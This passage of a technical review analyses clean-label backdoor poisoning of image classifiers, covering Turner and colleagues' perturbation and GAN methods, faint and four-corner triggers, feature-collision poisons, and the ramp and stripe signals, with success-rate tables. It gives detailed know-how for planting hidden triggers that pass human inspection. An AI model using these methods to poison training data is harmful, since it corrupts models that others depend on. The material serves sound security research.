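| 1,200 | 21.7 | 32 | Visibly distorted, often seems to show another class | Over 70% |

The plain clean-label baseline's success rate had stayed near zero with the same number of aeroplanes, so larger perturbations helped the attacker much more. But they also weakened the claim that the labels were correct. If an aeroplane has come to look like a ship, anyone who inspects it will think the label "aeroplane" is wrong, and the attack resembles a dirty-label attack. Turner and colleagues accepted a lower success rate and chose the ℓ2 bound of 300 for the rest of their work.

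### Results on CIFAR-10

Turner and colleagues attacked a residual network trained with the usual settings for CIFAR-10. They did not change the network's design or training procedure in any of their experiments, so the results apply to an attacker who only contributes data.

The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. In the released code, four of its pixels are white and five are black, with the white pixels forming an X without its top left arm. Turner and colleagues tested each of the ten classes as the target with 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 poisoned images, making 50 combinations for each method. They began with a fully visible trigger and no data augmentation.

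With adversarial perturbations and 75 poisoned images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes. For almost every class, this attack did much better than the plain clean-label baseline at every number of poisoned images tested except 20. GAN interpolation at $\tau$ = 0.2 also usually beat the baseline, most clearly with 75 and 300 images, but by a smaller margin than the perturbations.

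The dirty-label attack was very effective on this dataset with the same number of images. The clean-label attack is still weaker, because with that many images it failed more often than not on the other half of the classes.

In most cases, the poisoning had no visible effect on clean accuracy, which was about 87%, or 92% when Tsipras and colleagues trained with augmentation. The exception was again when they poisoned all 5,000 images in the class, which makes the network rely on the trigger alone.

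The released code measures the attack success rate slightly differently from the paper. The paper excludes test images that belong to the target class, while the code excludes images that the network already assigns to that class without the trigger. If the target class is aeroplane, the code therefore excludes a bird that the network misclassifies as an aeroplane even without the trigger. It also counts as successes the few real aeroplanes that the network classifies correctly only when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is near 90%, so neither difference should change the results much.

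### A fainter trigger

The perturbation bound does not cover the trigger, which the attacker adds afterwards. A full-strength square on a mid-grey corner changes 27 colour values by about 127 each, an ℓ2 change of roughly 660. The trigger can therefore change the image more than twice as much as the perturbation does. It is easy to notice because the change is confined to nine pixels.

Turner and colleagues made the trigger fainter by adjusting the existing pixels instead of replacing them. They added a chosen amplitude to all three colour channels of each pixel where the pattern is white, subtracted it where the pattern is black, and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 255. At an amplitude of 16, a pixel value of 100 becomes 116 or 84. At 255, the result is the original black-and-white square.

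They tested amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 with dogs as the target. With 20 or 75 poisoned images, the success rate was near zero. With 300 or more, all three amplitudes worked, and stronger triggers worked better. Tsipras and colleagues report that with 300 images, the success rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64, then stayed roughly constant up to 255.

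### Surviving flips and crops

Data augmentation reduced the attack's success rate to close to zero for almost every target class and number of images when Turner and colleagues used a single faint square in one corner as the trigger.

The settings in the released code help explain this. During training, the code shifts each image by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 25 equally likely positions, and then flips half of the images from left to right. The square in the bottom right corner stays complete in nine of the 25 positions, or 36% of the time. It appears unflipped and in its original place once in 50 times. The code does not shift or flip the test images, so the network has to recognise a pattern that seldom appeared in that form during training.

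Turner and colleagues solved the problem by placing the trigger in all four corners. A shift of up to two pixels can damage the squares along one or two edges, but it always leaves at least one corner complete. The squares on the left mirror those on the right, so flipping the picture only swaps them.

In a test with frogs as the target and an amplitude of 32, the four-corner trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time with augmentation and at least 300 poisoned images. The larger number of altered pixels is probably not the main reason, because without augmentation, four corners did hardly better than one. Augmentation made the four-corner attack more successful. Turner and colleagues suspect that the varied images are harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger, but this comparison does not test that idea.

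The solution works because the crops are small and the flips are horizontal. Much larger crops could remove all four corners at once, but the experiments did not test them.

### A strong trigger at test time

The complete attack combines the perturbation at $\varepsilon$ = 300 with a faint four-corner trigger and targets a network trained with augmentation. In 2018, Turner and colleagues used a trigger amplitude of 32 and planted a working backdoor for most of the ten classes. In the 2019 version, Tsipras and colleagues lowered the amplitude to 16 and tested each network with both the faint trigger and a full-strength one.

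The attacker needs to hide the trigger in the training images, which somebody may inspect, but may not need to hide it when attacking the trained network. Chen and colleagues had already used this idea when they trained on faint glasses and tested with solid ones, and it worked even better here. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger raised the success rate to essentially 100%. A defender who tested only the faint trigger could therefore measure a low success rate for a backdoor that almost always works at full strength, and so underestimate the danger.

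The complete attack needs at least 300 poisoned images. The 75-image result used a fully visible square and training without augmentation. Turner and colleagues thus showed that the attack can work with very few images and that it can be inconspicuous, but not both at once. The strong trigger also helps only when nobody examines the test image. An attacker can add four black-and-white squares to a picture uploaded to an automatic service, but probably not to one submitted to a human reviewer.

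### An attacker who knows less

Tsipras and colleagues also tested a weaker version of each method.

First, they replaced the GAN with a plain mixture of pixels. The attacker takes a training image $x$ and a randomly chosen image $z$ from another dataset, CINIC-10, and computes

$$x' = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau z$$

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10, with images downsized from ImageNet. The mixture worked less well than the GAN but better than stamping the trigger on unaltered images. An attacker can therefore benefit from this approach without training a generative model.

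To generate the perturbations, Tsipras and colleagues trained a new surrogate model on 50,000 random images from CINIC-10. They chose a VGG design for it instead of a residual network because adversarial perturbations tend to transfer poorly between the two. The attack was less effective but still succeeded much more often than the baseline.

This is good evidence that the attacker does not need a copy of the victim's network or training data. But the attacker still had a large labelled dataset with the victim's ten classes and a surrogate trained on the same task. The test does not show how well the attack would work if the attacker had only data for a related task, such as classifying different animals and vehicles.

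### Who judged whether the labels looked right?

The attack is clean-label only if people agree with the labels. Turner's 2019 master's thesis, *Exploring the landscape of backdoor attacks on deep neural network models*, already calls this condition label-consistency and treats it as crucial for avoiding detection. The evidence that the images meet it comes from Tsipras and colleagues' own inspection. They write that all the images they inspected at $\tau$ = 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ = 300 were consistent with their labels.

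Turner and colleagues also applied the filter that had exposed the dirty-label attack to 300 poisoned aeroplane images from each of their own methods. As they expected, the filter could still flag poisoned images. One image with an adversarial perturbation was among the 20 it ranked as most suspicious, but its label looked correct. They then examined the 20 most suspicious poisoned images from each method. The GAN images were often heavily distorted, but none of the images was clearly mislabelled.

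The authors' inspection is weak evidence because they knew the correct labels and had used their own impressions to choose the bounds. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that knowing the label can make the object easier to see. A stronger test would ask people who had not seen the labels to name the object in each image.

Other attacks have often looked more suspicious to outsiders than their inventors expected. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students about images from 20 attacks, not including this one. The table shows how often, in per cent, the students noticed an alteration.

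| Images | Beside the original | With other clean images for reference |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (false alarms) | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Noise-based adversarial examples | 62.0 | 49.4 |
| Backdoor triggers in a small patch | 92.7 | 89.0 |

The noise-based group includes projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ bound of 8. The average squared change per colour value in those images was 35.1, and an ℓ2 bound of 300 allows at most 29.3 on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations are similar in size. This comparison casts some doubt on Turner and colleagues' impression that their altered images look much like the originals even side by side, but it is rough because perturbations from an adversarially trained surrogate may look different from ordinary noise. The figures for patches give clearer reason for concern about the full-strength square and support the decision to make it fainter.

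The students judged whether an image looked altered or suspicious, which is a stricter standard than label-consistency. A person may notice strange noise on an aeroplane and still agree that it is an aeroplane. Poisoned images must also meet the stricter standard to pass a careful inspection, and later researchers have tested for it. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. The participants did no better than guessing on images from Xiang and colleagues' own attack.

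## Why does making the images harder help?

Turner and colleagues expected a network to rely more on the trigger when the object in the picture was hard to recognise. Their experiments support much of this explanation but also suggest that difficulty alone does not produce a strong backdoor.

### Loss with and without the trigger

The most direct evidence comes from an attack on the automobile class. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 300 images using adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 bound of 300, then measured the network's loss on those images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss stayed high without the trigger, but with it the loss was similar to that on clean images, and often much lower. They report the same pattern for the other target classes.

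The two versions of each image differ only in the trigger, so the trigger must cause the difference in loss. The result also makes memorisation unlikely, because a network that had memorised the 300 pictures one by one would probably still recognise most of them without the small trigger in the corner.

Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the perturbed images were hard to classify, but they measured only that the network did not learn to classify them without the trigger. Once the trigger has brought the loss down, there is little loss left to drive further learning from those images. They do not report two results that would help test their explanation. The first is how quickly the loss falls when a network is trained on the perturbed images without any trigger, which would be a fairer test of difficulty. The second is the loss on stamped but otherwise unaltered images, which should stay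 low when the trigger is removed if the explanation is right.

Networks do not always learn the trigger first. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded loss curves for three other attacks on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a blended picture or faint stripes, the loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. When it was a small patch, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images, although the network eventually learned the backdoor. The researchers suspect that data augmentation obscured the patch.

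### Overruling a clear picture

At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a clear picture of something else, and the trigger has to outweigh everything in that picture. The earlier example, in which the trigger adds $w$ to the aeroplane score, shows why this is a separate requirement. Let $d_{\text{train}}$ be the lead of the strongest wrong class over "aeroplane" in a poisoned training image, and $d_{\text{test}}$ the lead of the true class over "aeroplane" in a test picture. Then

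$$w > d_{\text{train}} \text{ fits the training image}, \qquad w > d_{\text{test}} \text{ makes the attack work}$$

Suppose training raises $w$ until the network gives a poisoned image a 90% probability of being an aeroplane. The table compares two invented training images and shows, for each, what happens when the attacker then adds the trigger to a cat picture with a lead of 6.

| Poisoned aeroplane | Lead of strongest wrong class | w after training | Triggered cat picture |
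|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, all ten classes equally likely | 0 | 4.4 | "Cat" still leads by 1.6 |
| Perturbed, looks like a bird to the network | 4.6 | 6.8 | "Aeroplane" leads by 0.8 |

Both images are hard to classify, but only the perturbed one contains evidence that the trigger has to outweigh. With ten classes, an image that gives the network no information has a loss of about 2.3. The loss can be higher only if something in the image points to a wrong class. A relabelled cat image always contains such evidence because it is a clear picture of another class.

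Turner and colleagues use this idea to explain why adversarial perturbations worked better than GAN interpolation, especially when the perturbations were larger. Interpolated images are blurred and have few strong features of any class, while perturbed images contain features of a wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues add that people may not be able to see those features. The explanation is a conjecture, since neither version of the paper measures how strong the features of other classes are in the two kinds of image.

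Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, make a related point mathematically. A network can fit a clean-label poisoned training set without responding to the trigger on other classes, because the set contains no triggered pictures from those classes. They prove a limit on how often the attack fails, provided that the trigger meets three conditions:

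- It acts as adversarial noise, so a network trained on clean data gives triggered target-class images a low probability of belonging to their own class.
- It is similar from image to image.
- It is a shortcut, meaning that poisoning changes the target-class probability by about the same amount for the trigger alone as for the trigger on a picture.

The limit depends on the loss on the poisoned training set. Yu and colleagues point out that the network has to fit these images very well, not just classify them correctly. In the example above, this corresponds to $w$ rising well above $d_{\text{train}}$. But in Yu and colleagues' attack, the perturbation is itself the trigger and is also present at test time. Turner and colleagues' attacker leaves the perturbation out at test time, so the theorem supports the general idea but doesn't cover Turner and colleagues' attack.

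### Adding random noise

Turner and colleagues tested their conjecture by adding Gaussian noise, instead of a computed perturbation, to pictures of dogs before stamping the trigger on them. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1 to 256 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A little noise made the attack somewhat more successful, but a lot of noise made it much less successful.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect, because heavy noise would then have helped the most, and it didn't. Turner and colleagues argue that a very noisy image contains no meaningful information about any class, so the network can fit its label by giving the trigger only a small weight. That weight is too small to outweigh the content of a clear test image.

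The result of the noise test has another possible explanation. Heavy noise appears in all the poisoned images and in none of the clean ones, so the network could learn to associate the noise itself with dogs. The attack would then fail because the attacker adds only the trigger at test time. The blur in GAN images could have the same effect. The loss measurements count against this explanation for adversarial perturbations, because the loss stayed high when the perturbation was present without the trigger. Similar measurements for noisy and interpolated images could help distinguish the two explanations, but Tsipras and colleagues do not report any.

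A theory of relabelled data gives some support to the idea that a backdoor is weaker when the poisoned examples are easy to fit. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove for simple classifiers that strengthening the trigger in training, while keeping it fixed at test time, makes the attack more successful only up to a point. Beyond that, the poisoned examples are so easy to fit that the classifier gives the trigger less weight, and the attack's success falls. They found the same rise and fall with a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

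### Standard and adversarially trained surrogates

The choice of surrogate also affects how much a perturbed image resembles a wrong class. Turner and colleagues saw a large difference between the adversarially trained surrogate and the ordinary one only at bounds above 300. They don't show success rates for those bounds, but they explain the difference by saying that perturbations from the adversarially trained surrogate look more like other classes, which implies that it did better there.

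This fits the idea that evidence for a wrong class helps the attacker. However, perturbations from a standard network might also transfer less well to the victim's network, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The result at 300 matters more because the actual attack uses that bound. Visible features of another class do not seem necessary there, so if the perturbations work by adding evidence for a wrong class, much of that evidence must be hard for people to see.

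### Poisoning the whole class

When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class, clean accuracy fell by up to ten points, which is about what a network loses on CIFAR-10 if it gets one of the ten classes entirely wrong. The training pictures still showed the objects, so the network could have learned to recognise them as well. It did not, which suggests that the trigger was the easier cue.

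In an ordinary attack, the network has to learn what the object looks like to classify thousands of clean target-class images, and it can then recognise the object in the poisoned images too. When the whole class is poisoned, the network no longer has to learn this, because the trigger is in every target-class image. Every training image without the trigger also belongs to another class, so the network can learn to rule out the target class whenever the trigger is missing. The drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network depends on the trigger to recognise the target class, but it does not show that adding the trigger to a clear picture of another class would make the network misclassify it.

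### Data augmentation

It is harder to explain why data augmentation helps the four-corner attack. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that it helps by making the learning task harder, but augmentation also raised clean accuracy. The network had become better at recognising ordinary content, which by itself should make the trigger less necessary.

Augmentation might also help because it makes individual pictures harder to memorise, and because it shows the network the trigger in more positions, which could help the network detect the trigger more reliably. To test whether augmentation makes the network rely more on the trigger, one could train networks with and without augmentation and compare their loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed.

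### Triggers as strong features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues retested the effect of the perturbation in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Their group includes Mądry, so this is not a fully independent check. They trained a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and measured its accuracy after adding the trigger to all the test images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The table shows their results in per cent.

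| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1.5 | 86.9 | 75.6 |
| Perturbed | 5 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Unperturbed | 5 | 86.9 | 71.7 |
| Unperturbed | 10 | 87.0 | 52.1 |

At the 5% rate, the trigger lowered accuracy by about 45 points with perturbed images and 15 points with unperturbed ones. Perturbing the images helped the attacker more than doubling the number of poisoned images did. The rates are probably percentages of the target class, which would mean 75, 250 and 500 images. If they were percentages of the whole training set, the 10% rate would cover every image in the class, and clean accuracy should have dropped sharply.

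Khaddaj and colleagues treat the trigger as one feature among many, like a cat's ears. They define the strength of a feature as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Here $g(k)$ is the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images have it. The output is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score among the other classes. A feature is strong if $g(k)$ increases greatly when one more training image has the feature.

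For each attack, researchers trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data and estimated how much the poisoned images affected the output on every training image. These estimates separated poisoned from clean images with a score of 99.9% when the poisoned images were perturbed and at least 97% when they were not, where 50% is chance. The trigger is therefore a distinctive feature even without perturbation, and perturbing the images seems only to make the network rely on it more.

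### Choosing images that are already hard

A perturbation makes an image harder but also adds new features to it. An attacker can avoid adding features by selecting images that are already hard. To find such images, Nguyen and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from every image in the target class. They then chose the images whose features differed most, on average, from those of their 50 nearest neighbours in the class.

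With 250 stamped aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, selecting which images to stamp raised the patch's success rate on a ResNet-18 from 30.8% to 90.0%, without any perturbation. This is strong evidence that difficulty matters, but selection helped much less on German traffic signs. When a fifth of the class was stamped, roughly 300 images, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with selected images and 6.1% with random ones. Networks classify these signs so accurately that even the most unusual ones may not be very hard. One of the other selection methods did slightly worse than random choice when the trigger was faint stripes.

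Wu and colleagues compared several measures of difficulty using 500 CIFAR-10 images of the target class. One was the loss on each image. Another was how often a network "forgot" the image during training, classifying it wrongly after earlier classifying it correctly. A third combined forgetting with a preference for images that the network confused with a variety of classes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

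| Images chosen | Patch | Blended picture | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.2 | 53.4 | 1.4 |
| Highest loss | 52.7 | 59.4 | 28.0 |
| Most often forgotten | 71.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| Often forgotten, with varied wrong answers | 82.1 | 82.3 | 77.1 |

The kind of difficulty matters. One possible explanation is that when a network confuses an image with several classes, the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for each of them, which would help the attack work on more kinds of test picture. The benefit also depends on how the attacker combines the two measures. Another weighting reached only 68.7% with the patch, less than forgetting alone.

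Choosing hard images is less useful when the attacker changes the labels. In *BackdoorBench*, selecting the images whose true class a network was least sure of generally worked worse than selecting at random when 1% of the training set was poisoned. This makes sense if the false label already makes every image hard, and the trigger has less evidence for the true class to outweigh in an unclear image. But images with nearly equal probabilities for their top two classes did about as well as random ones, which fits this explanation less well.

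### A strong trigger on ordinary images

Hard images are not essential. The faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues worked with 20 randomly chosen images, too few for Turner and colleagues' perturbations to give a clear advantage. Yang and colleagues made the trigger easier to learn instead of making the images harder. They looked for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

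where $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. This quantity is large when the pattern changes an image in a way that natural images rarely vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel stands out strongly. Yang and colleagues derived the checkerboard from a general assumption about this smoothness, without using any training images.

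The derivation shows that the pattern is distinctive under that assumption, but only the experiments show that networks learn to link it to the target class. A likely reason is that they learn such a distinctive trigger before they learn to recognise the object.

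## Which other early attacks kept the labels correct?

In April 2018, before Turner and colleagues' work, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described poisoning a deep network with correctly labelled images. The attack used no trigger and changed the network's answer for only one chosen test image. That August, *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues, 2018) described adding a trigger to correctly labelled images, but the attack was also meant to stop the network from recognising those objects without the trigger. In February 2019, *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) described planting an ordinary backdoor by adding a faint signal to images of the target class and changing nothing else.

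| Attack | Date | What the attacker adds to a test image | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | April 2018 | Nothing | One chosen image gets the wrong answer |
| Alberti and colleagues | August 2018 | One altered pixel | Images with the pixel get the wrong answer, and so do target-class images without it |
| Turner and colleagues | 2018 | A small pattern in one or more corners | Images with the trigger get the wrong answer, and clean images the right one |
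| Barni and colleagues | February 2019 | A faint signal over the whole image | The same |

Turner and colleagues' attack is therefore the first of these to plant a backdoor in the usual sense, in which the network still handles clean images normally. The idea of poisoning with correct labels is older. Tsipras and colleagues list earlier work that targeted particular test images and called such poisons "defensible", "plausible" or "visually indistinguishable". Turner and colleagues credit Shafahi and colleagues with the idea of clean labels.

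### Making two images look alike to the network

Shafahi and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot alter the test image, for example because a guard watches the camera at a building's entrance. The attacker picks one test image in advance, such as a photograph of a fish, and tries to make the network classify it as a dog. The poison is a picture of a dog, slightly altered so that the network's inner layers respond to it as they do to the fish.

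Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer when it processes image $x$. These numbers are the image's features. Let $t$ be the chosen test image and $b$ an ordinary picture of a dog. The attacker looks for the poison

$$p = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the poison's features are close to those of the fish. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. The second term is small when the poison still looks like the original dog, so a person labeling it will choose "dog". The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

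The attacker starts with $x = b$ and repeats two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the picture's features closer to those of the fish. The second moves the picture back towards $b$ by taking a weighted average of the two. The calculation requires the network's weights, so Shafahi and colleagues assume that the victim starts from a publicly available network. Their attacker does not need to know the training data.

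### One poison for a retrained last layer

The first experiment used InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet. The victim retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image and one poison image. It succeeded every time, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Clean accuracy, which was 99.5% without poisoning, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

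One poison can be enough because the features stay fixed. The last layer gives an image a score $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$, where $w$ and $c$ are what the victim retrains, and a positive score means "dog". The scores of the poison and the test image can differ only by a limited amount:

$$|s(p) - s(t)| \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert f(p) - f(t) \rVert_2$$

Training pushes $s(p)$ above zero because the poison's label is "dog". If the features of $p$ and $t$ are close enough, $s(t)$ must also rise above zero. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees in the boundary between the classes.

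The perfect success rate also depended on the small training set. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. After they added cats as a third class, though, the attack still worked on all 100 test images they tried.

### About 50 poisons when every layer learns

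A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trying to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the aeroplane had nearly the same features. During retraining, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog's features were again close to those of other frogs. The aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes, and the decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved.

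The poison had exploited a flaw in the network's early layers, and retraining on the poison with its own label corrected that flaw. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a faint copy of the test image, which they call a watermark, because retraining could not easily remove it. Before computing the perturbation, they blended it into the base picture at a ratio of 0.2 or 0.3, using the same formula as Chen and colleagues' blended trigger. They also made many poisons, each from a different base picture. To resist the attack, the network would have to learn features that separate the test image from all of the poisons, even though each contains part of it.

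With 50 watermarked dog images, the network misclassified the chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Each such figure comes from 30 trials, so it could easily be off by ten points or more. For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for the 50 the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. Further tests showed that the attack needed the feature collision, the watermark and a variety of base images.

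In these tests, the victim started with a trained network and retrained it for ten passes at a very low learning rate. The results therefore don't show how well the attack works on a network trained from scratch, as the networks in Turner and colleagues' experiments were.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker, this one does not have to add anything at test time, because the test image itself serves as the pattern. But the 50 poisons make the network misclassify only that one image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) likewise separates such attacks from backdoor attacks, and classifies Turner and colleagues' attack as a backdoor attack.

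### One pixel in every image of a class

Alberti and colleagues came closer to a clean-label backdoor. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every CIFAR-10 training and validation image of an aeroplane. At test time, they made the same change to images of cars, hoping the network would classify them as aeroplanes.

They trained six networks. With VGG-16, the error rate on the altered cars was 90.1%, compared with 5.3% for a network trained on untampered data. With DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, it was 60.7%, compared with 2.6%. These figures count every wrong answer, not only "aeroplane", so they are not attack success rates as defined here.

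Alberti and colleagues also required the network to misclassify aeroplanes that lacked the altered pixel, which an ordinary backdoor attacker would avoid. A user who relied on the tampered validation set would see nothing wrong, but anyone who tested the network on their own photographs could find that it no longer recognised aeroplanes. Turner and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they poisoned an entire class. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is undesirable in a real attack and leave fixing it to future work.

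Barni and colleagues cite the one-pixel attack as the only earlier backdoor with correct labels that they knew of, and do not mention Turner and colleagues. They explain that the trigger in the one-pixel attack is both sufficient and necessary for the network to predict the target class, whereas a backdoor that preserves clean accuracy needs a trigger that is sufficient but not necessary. This is harder to achieve because the network must also learn what the real objects look like.

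### A faint signal over the whole image

Barni and colleagues designed the trigger to suit the dataset and made no other change to the images. The attacker adds the same signal $v$ to a share $\alpha$ of the target-class images, and needs neither a surrogate model nor knowledge of the victim's network.

For MNIST, the signal is a ramp that gets brighter from left to right. In column $j$ of an image with $m$ columns, every pixel gains

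$$v(j) = \frac{j\,\Delta}{m}$$

At a strength $\Delta$ of 30, the ramp's brightness rises by about one unit per column on the 0-to-255 scale, reaching 30 at the right edge. Barni and colleagues chose a ramp because MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, on which a gradual change is easy for a network to detect and hard for a person to see.

Traffic-sign photographs are too varied for that. Barni and colleagues report that the ramp was hard for the network to detect there, so they used vertical stripes that follow a sine wave:

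$$v(j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the number of waves across the image. With $f = 6$ and an image 32 columns wide, the stripes repeat every 5.3 pixels. The researchers judged the stripes almost invisible at a strength of 20.

The stripes are faint at each pixel but large in total. If no values are clipped, they change a 32-by-32 colour image by an ℓ2 distance of about 784. A full-strength corner square on a grey background changes it by roughly 660, and Turner and colleagues limited their perturbations to 300.

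### Results on handwritten digits

Barni and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on MNIST. They added the ramp, at a strength of 30, to 20%, 30% or 40% of the images of one digit, which is roughly 1,200, 1,800 or 2,400 of about 6,000 images. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, when the ramp at test time had the same strength and when it was twice as strong.

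| Target digit | 20%, test strength 30 | 20%, test strength 60 | 30%, test strength 30 | 30%, test strength 60 | 40%, test strength 30 | 40%, test strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 91 | 71 | 88 | 85 | 96 |
| 4 | 23 | 34 | 67 | 86 | 69 | 88 |
| 7 | 28 | 45 | 49 | 77 | 70 | 86 |
| 9 | 67 | 86 | 73 | 88 | 91 | 99 |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout. Averaged over the four digits, the success rate at a test strength of 30 rose from 49% to 65% and then 79% as the share increased. The results for the digit 2 fell slightly between the first two shares, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. Below a share of 20%, the attack quickly became less effective.

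The choice of digit mattered most at the lowest poisoning share, where the success rate varied from 23% to 77%. Strengthening the test signal further only partly made up for a low initial success rate. At a strength of 80, the network classified triggered digits as 4s in 44% of cases when 20% of the class was poisoned, and in 90% when 30% was poisoned.

Barni and colleagues conclude that their attack needs to poison a share ten times larger than attacks with false labels, for which they cite 1% to 4%. This comparison holds only if the cited figures are shares of a single class, as their own are. Their 20% to 40% of one digit is only about 2% to 4% of MNIST. Their 1,200 images are 16 times the roughly 75 relabelled images that Turner and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10.

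### Results on traffic signs

For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on the 16 most common classes of the German dataset. They added stripes at a strength of 20 to a fifth of the target class, about 200 images. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% for every class. The table shows the percentage of striped signs that the network assigned to the target class.

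| Target sign | Test strength 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (class 1) | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| Danger (class 13) | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

These figures average only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, out of the 15 that were not the target, so they are higher than the average over all 15 would be. If the attack never succeeded on the other eight, the 83% for class 1 would fall to 39%, assuming equal class sizes, so the true figure is between the two. When the target was a speed-limit sign, the attack generally worked best on other speed-limit signs, as one would expect since they look similar.

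Poisoning more of the class hardly improved the attack on traffic signs. In their conference slides, Barni and colleagues say the attack was less effective on traffic signs than on MNIST.

### Why a signal could work where the corner patch failed

The plain clean-label baseline also changed its images only by adding the trigger, and it mostly failed. The attacks differ in the share of images poisoned, the strength of the trigger at test time, the dataset and the area the trigger covers.

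The share of images poisoned cannot be the whole explanation. When Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of an MNIST class, about 1,200 images, the ramp succeeded more than half the time for two of four target digits without any boost at test time. Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 images, but their attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of ten classes. Still, Barni and colleagues' best results owe a lot to poisoning larger shares.

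Barni and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger test signal by changing only its strength and keeping the trained network the same. With 30% of the class poisoned, doubling the strength raised the average attack success rate over the four digits from 65% to 85%. The baseline couldn't gain in this way because its patch was already at full strength in training. They do not report how the stronger signals affected a network without a backdoor, so some of the gain could come from the signal distorting the picture. The stronger test signal also can't explain why the attack often worked at the training strength.

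The dataset matters at least because a signal suits some images better than others. The ramp suited dark backgrounds but not photographs. Even Koffas and colleagues' large patches did poorly on Fashion-MNIST, so simple greyscale pictures are not easier to attack with every trigger. Nguyen and colleagues found that the stripes also work on the more varied pictures in CIFAR-10.

Some later tests of the stripes used far more poisoned images. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports a success rate of 99.91% with an "injection rate" of 8%. If that means 8% of a whole dataset with ten equal classes, it is 80% of the target class, the same share that *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) used for this attack. Such results are weak evidence of whether the stripes work with a few hundred images.

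The signal's large area plausibly helps the attack on a convolutional network, because stripes can activate the same filter at hundreds of positions, while a small patch activates it at only a few. Two later papers each stamped different triggers on equal numbers of randomly chosen images, which allows a comparison. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Images stamped | Patch | Blended picture | Stripes |
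|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 250 | 31 | 29 | 50 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 250 | 63 | 17 | 22 |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 37 | 53 | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7 | 40 | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 51 | 66 | not reported |

Covering the whole picture often helped, most of all with 100 images on CIFAR-100, but on VGG19 the patch did far better than the other two triggers. The colour-reducing triggers that Wu and colleagues tested also cover the whole picture but failed almost completely on random images. A large trigger is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful attack, and the benefit of size depends on the network, the pattern and the pattern's strength.

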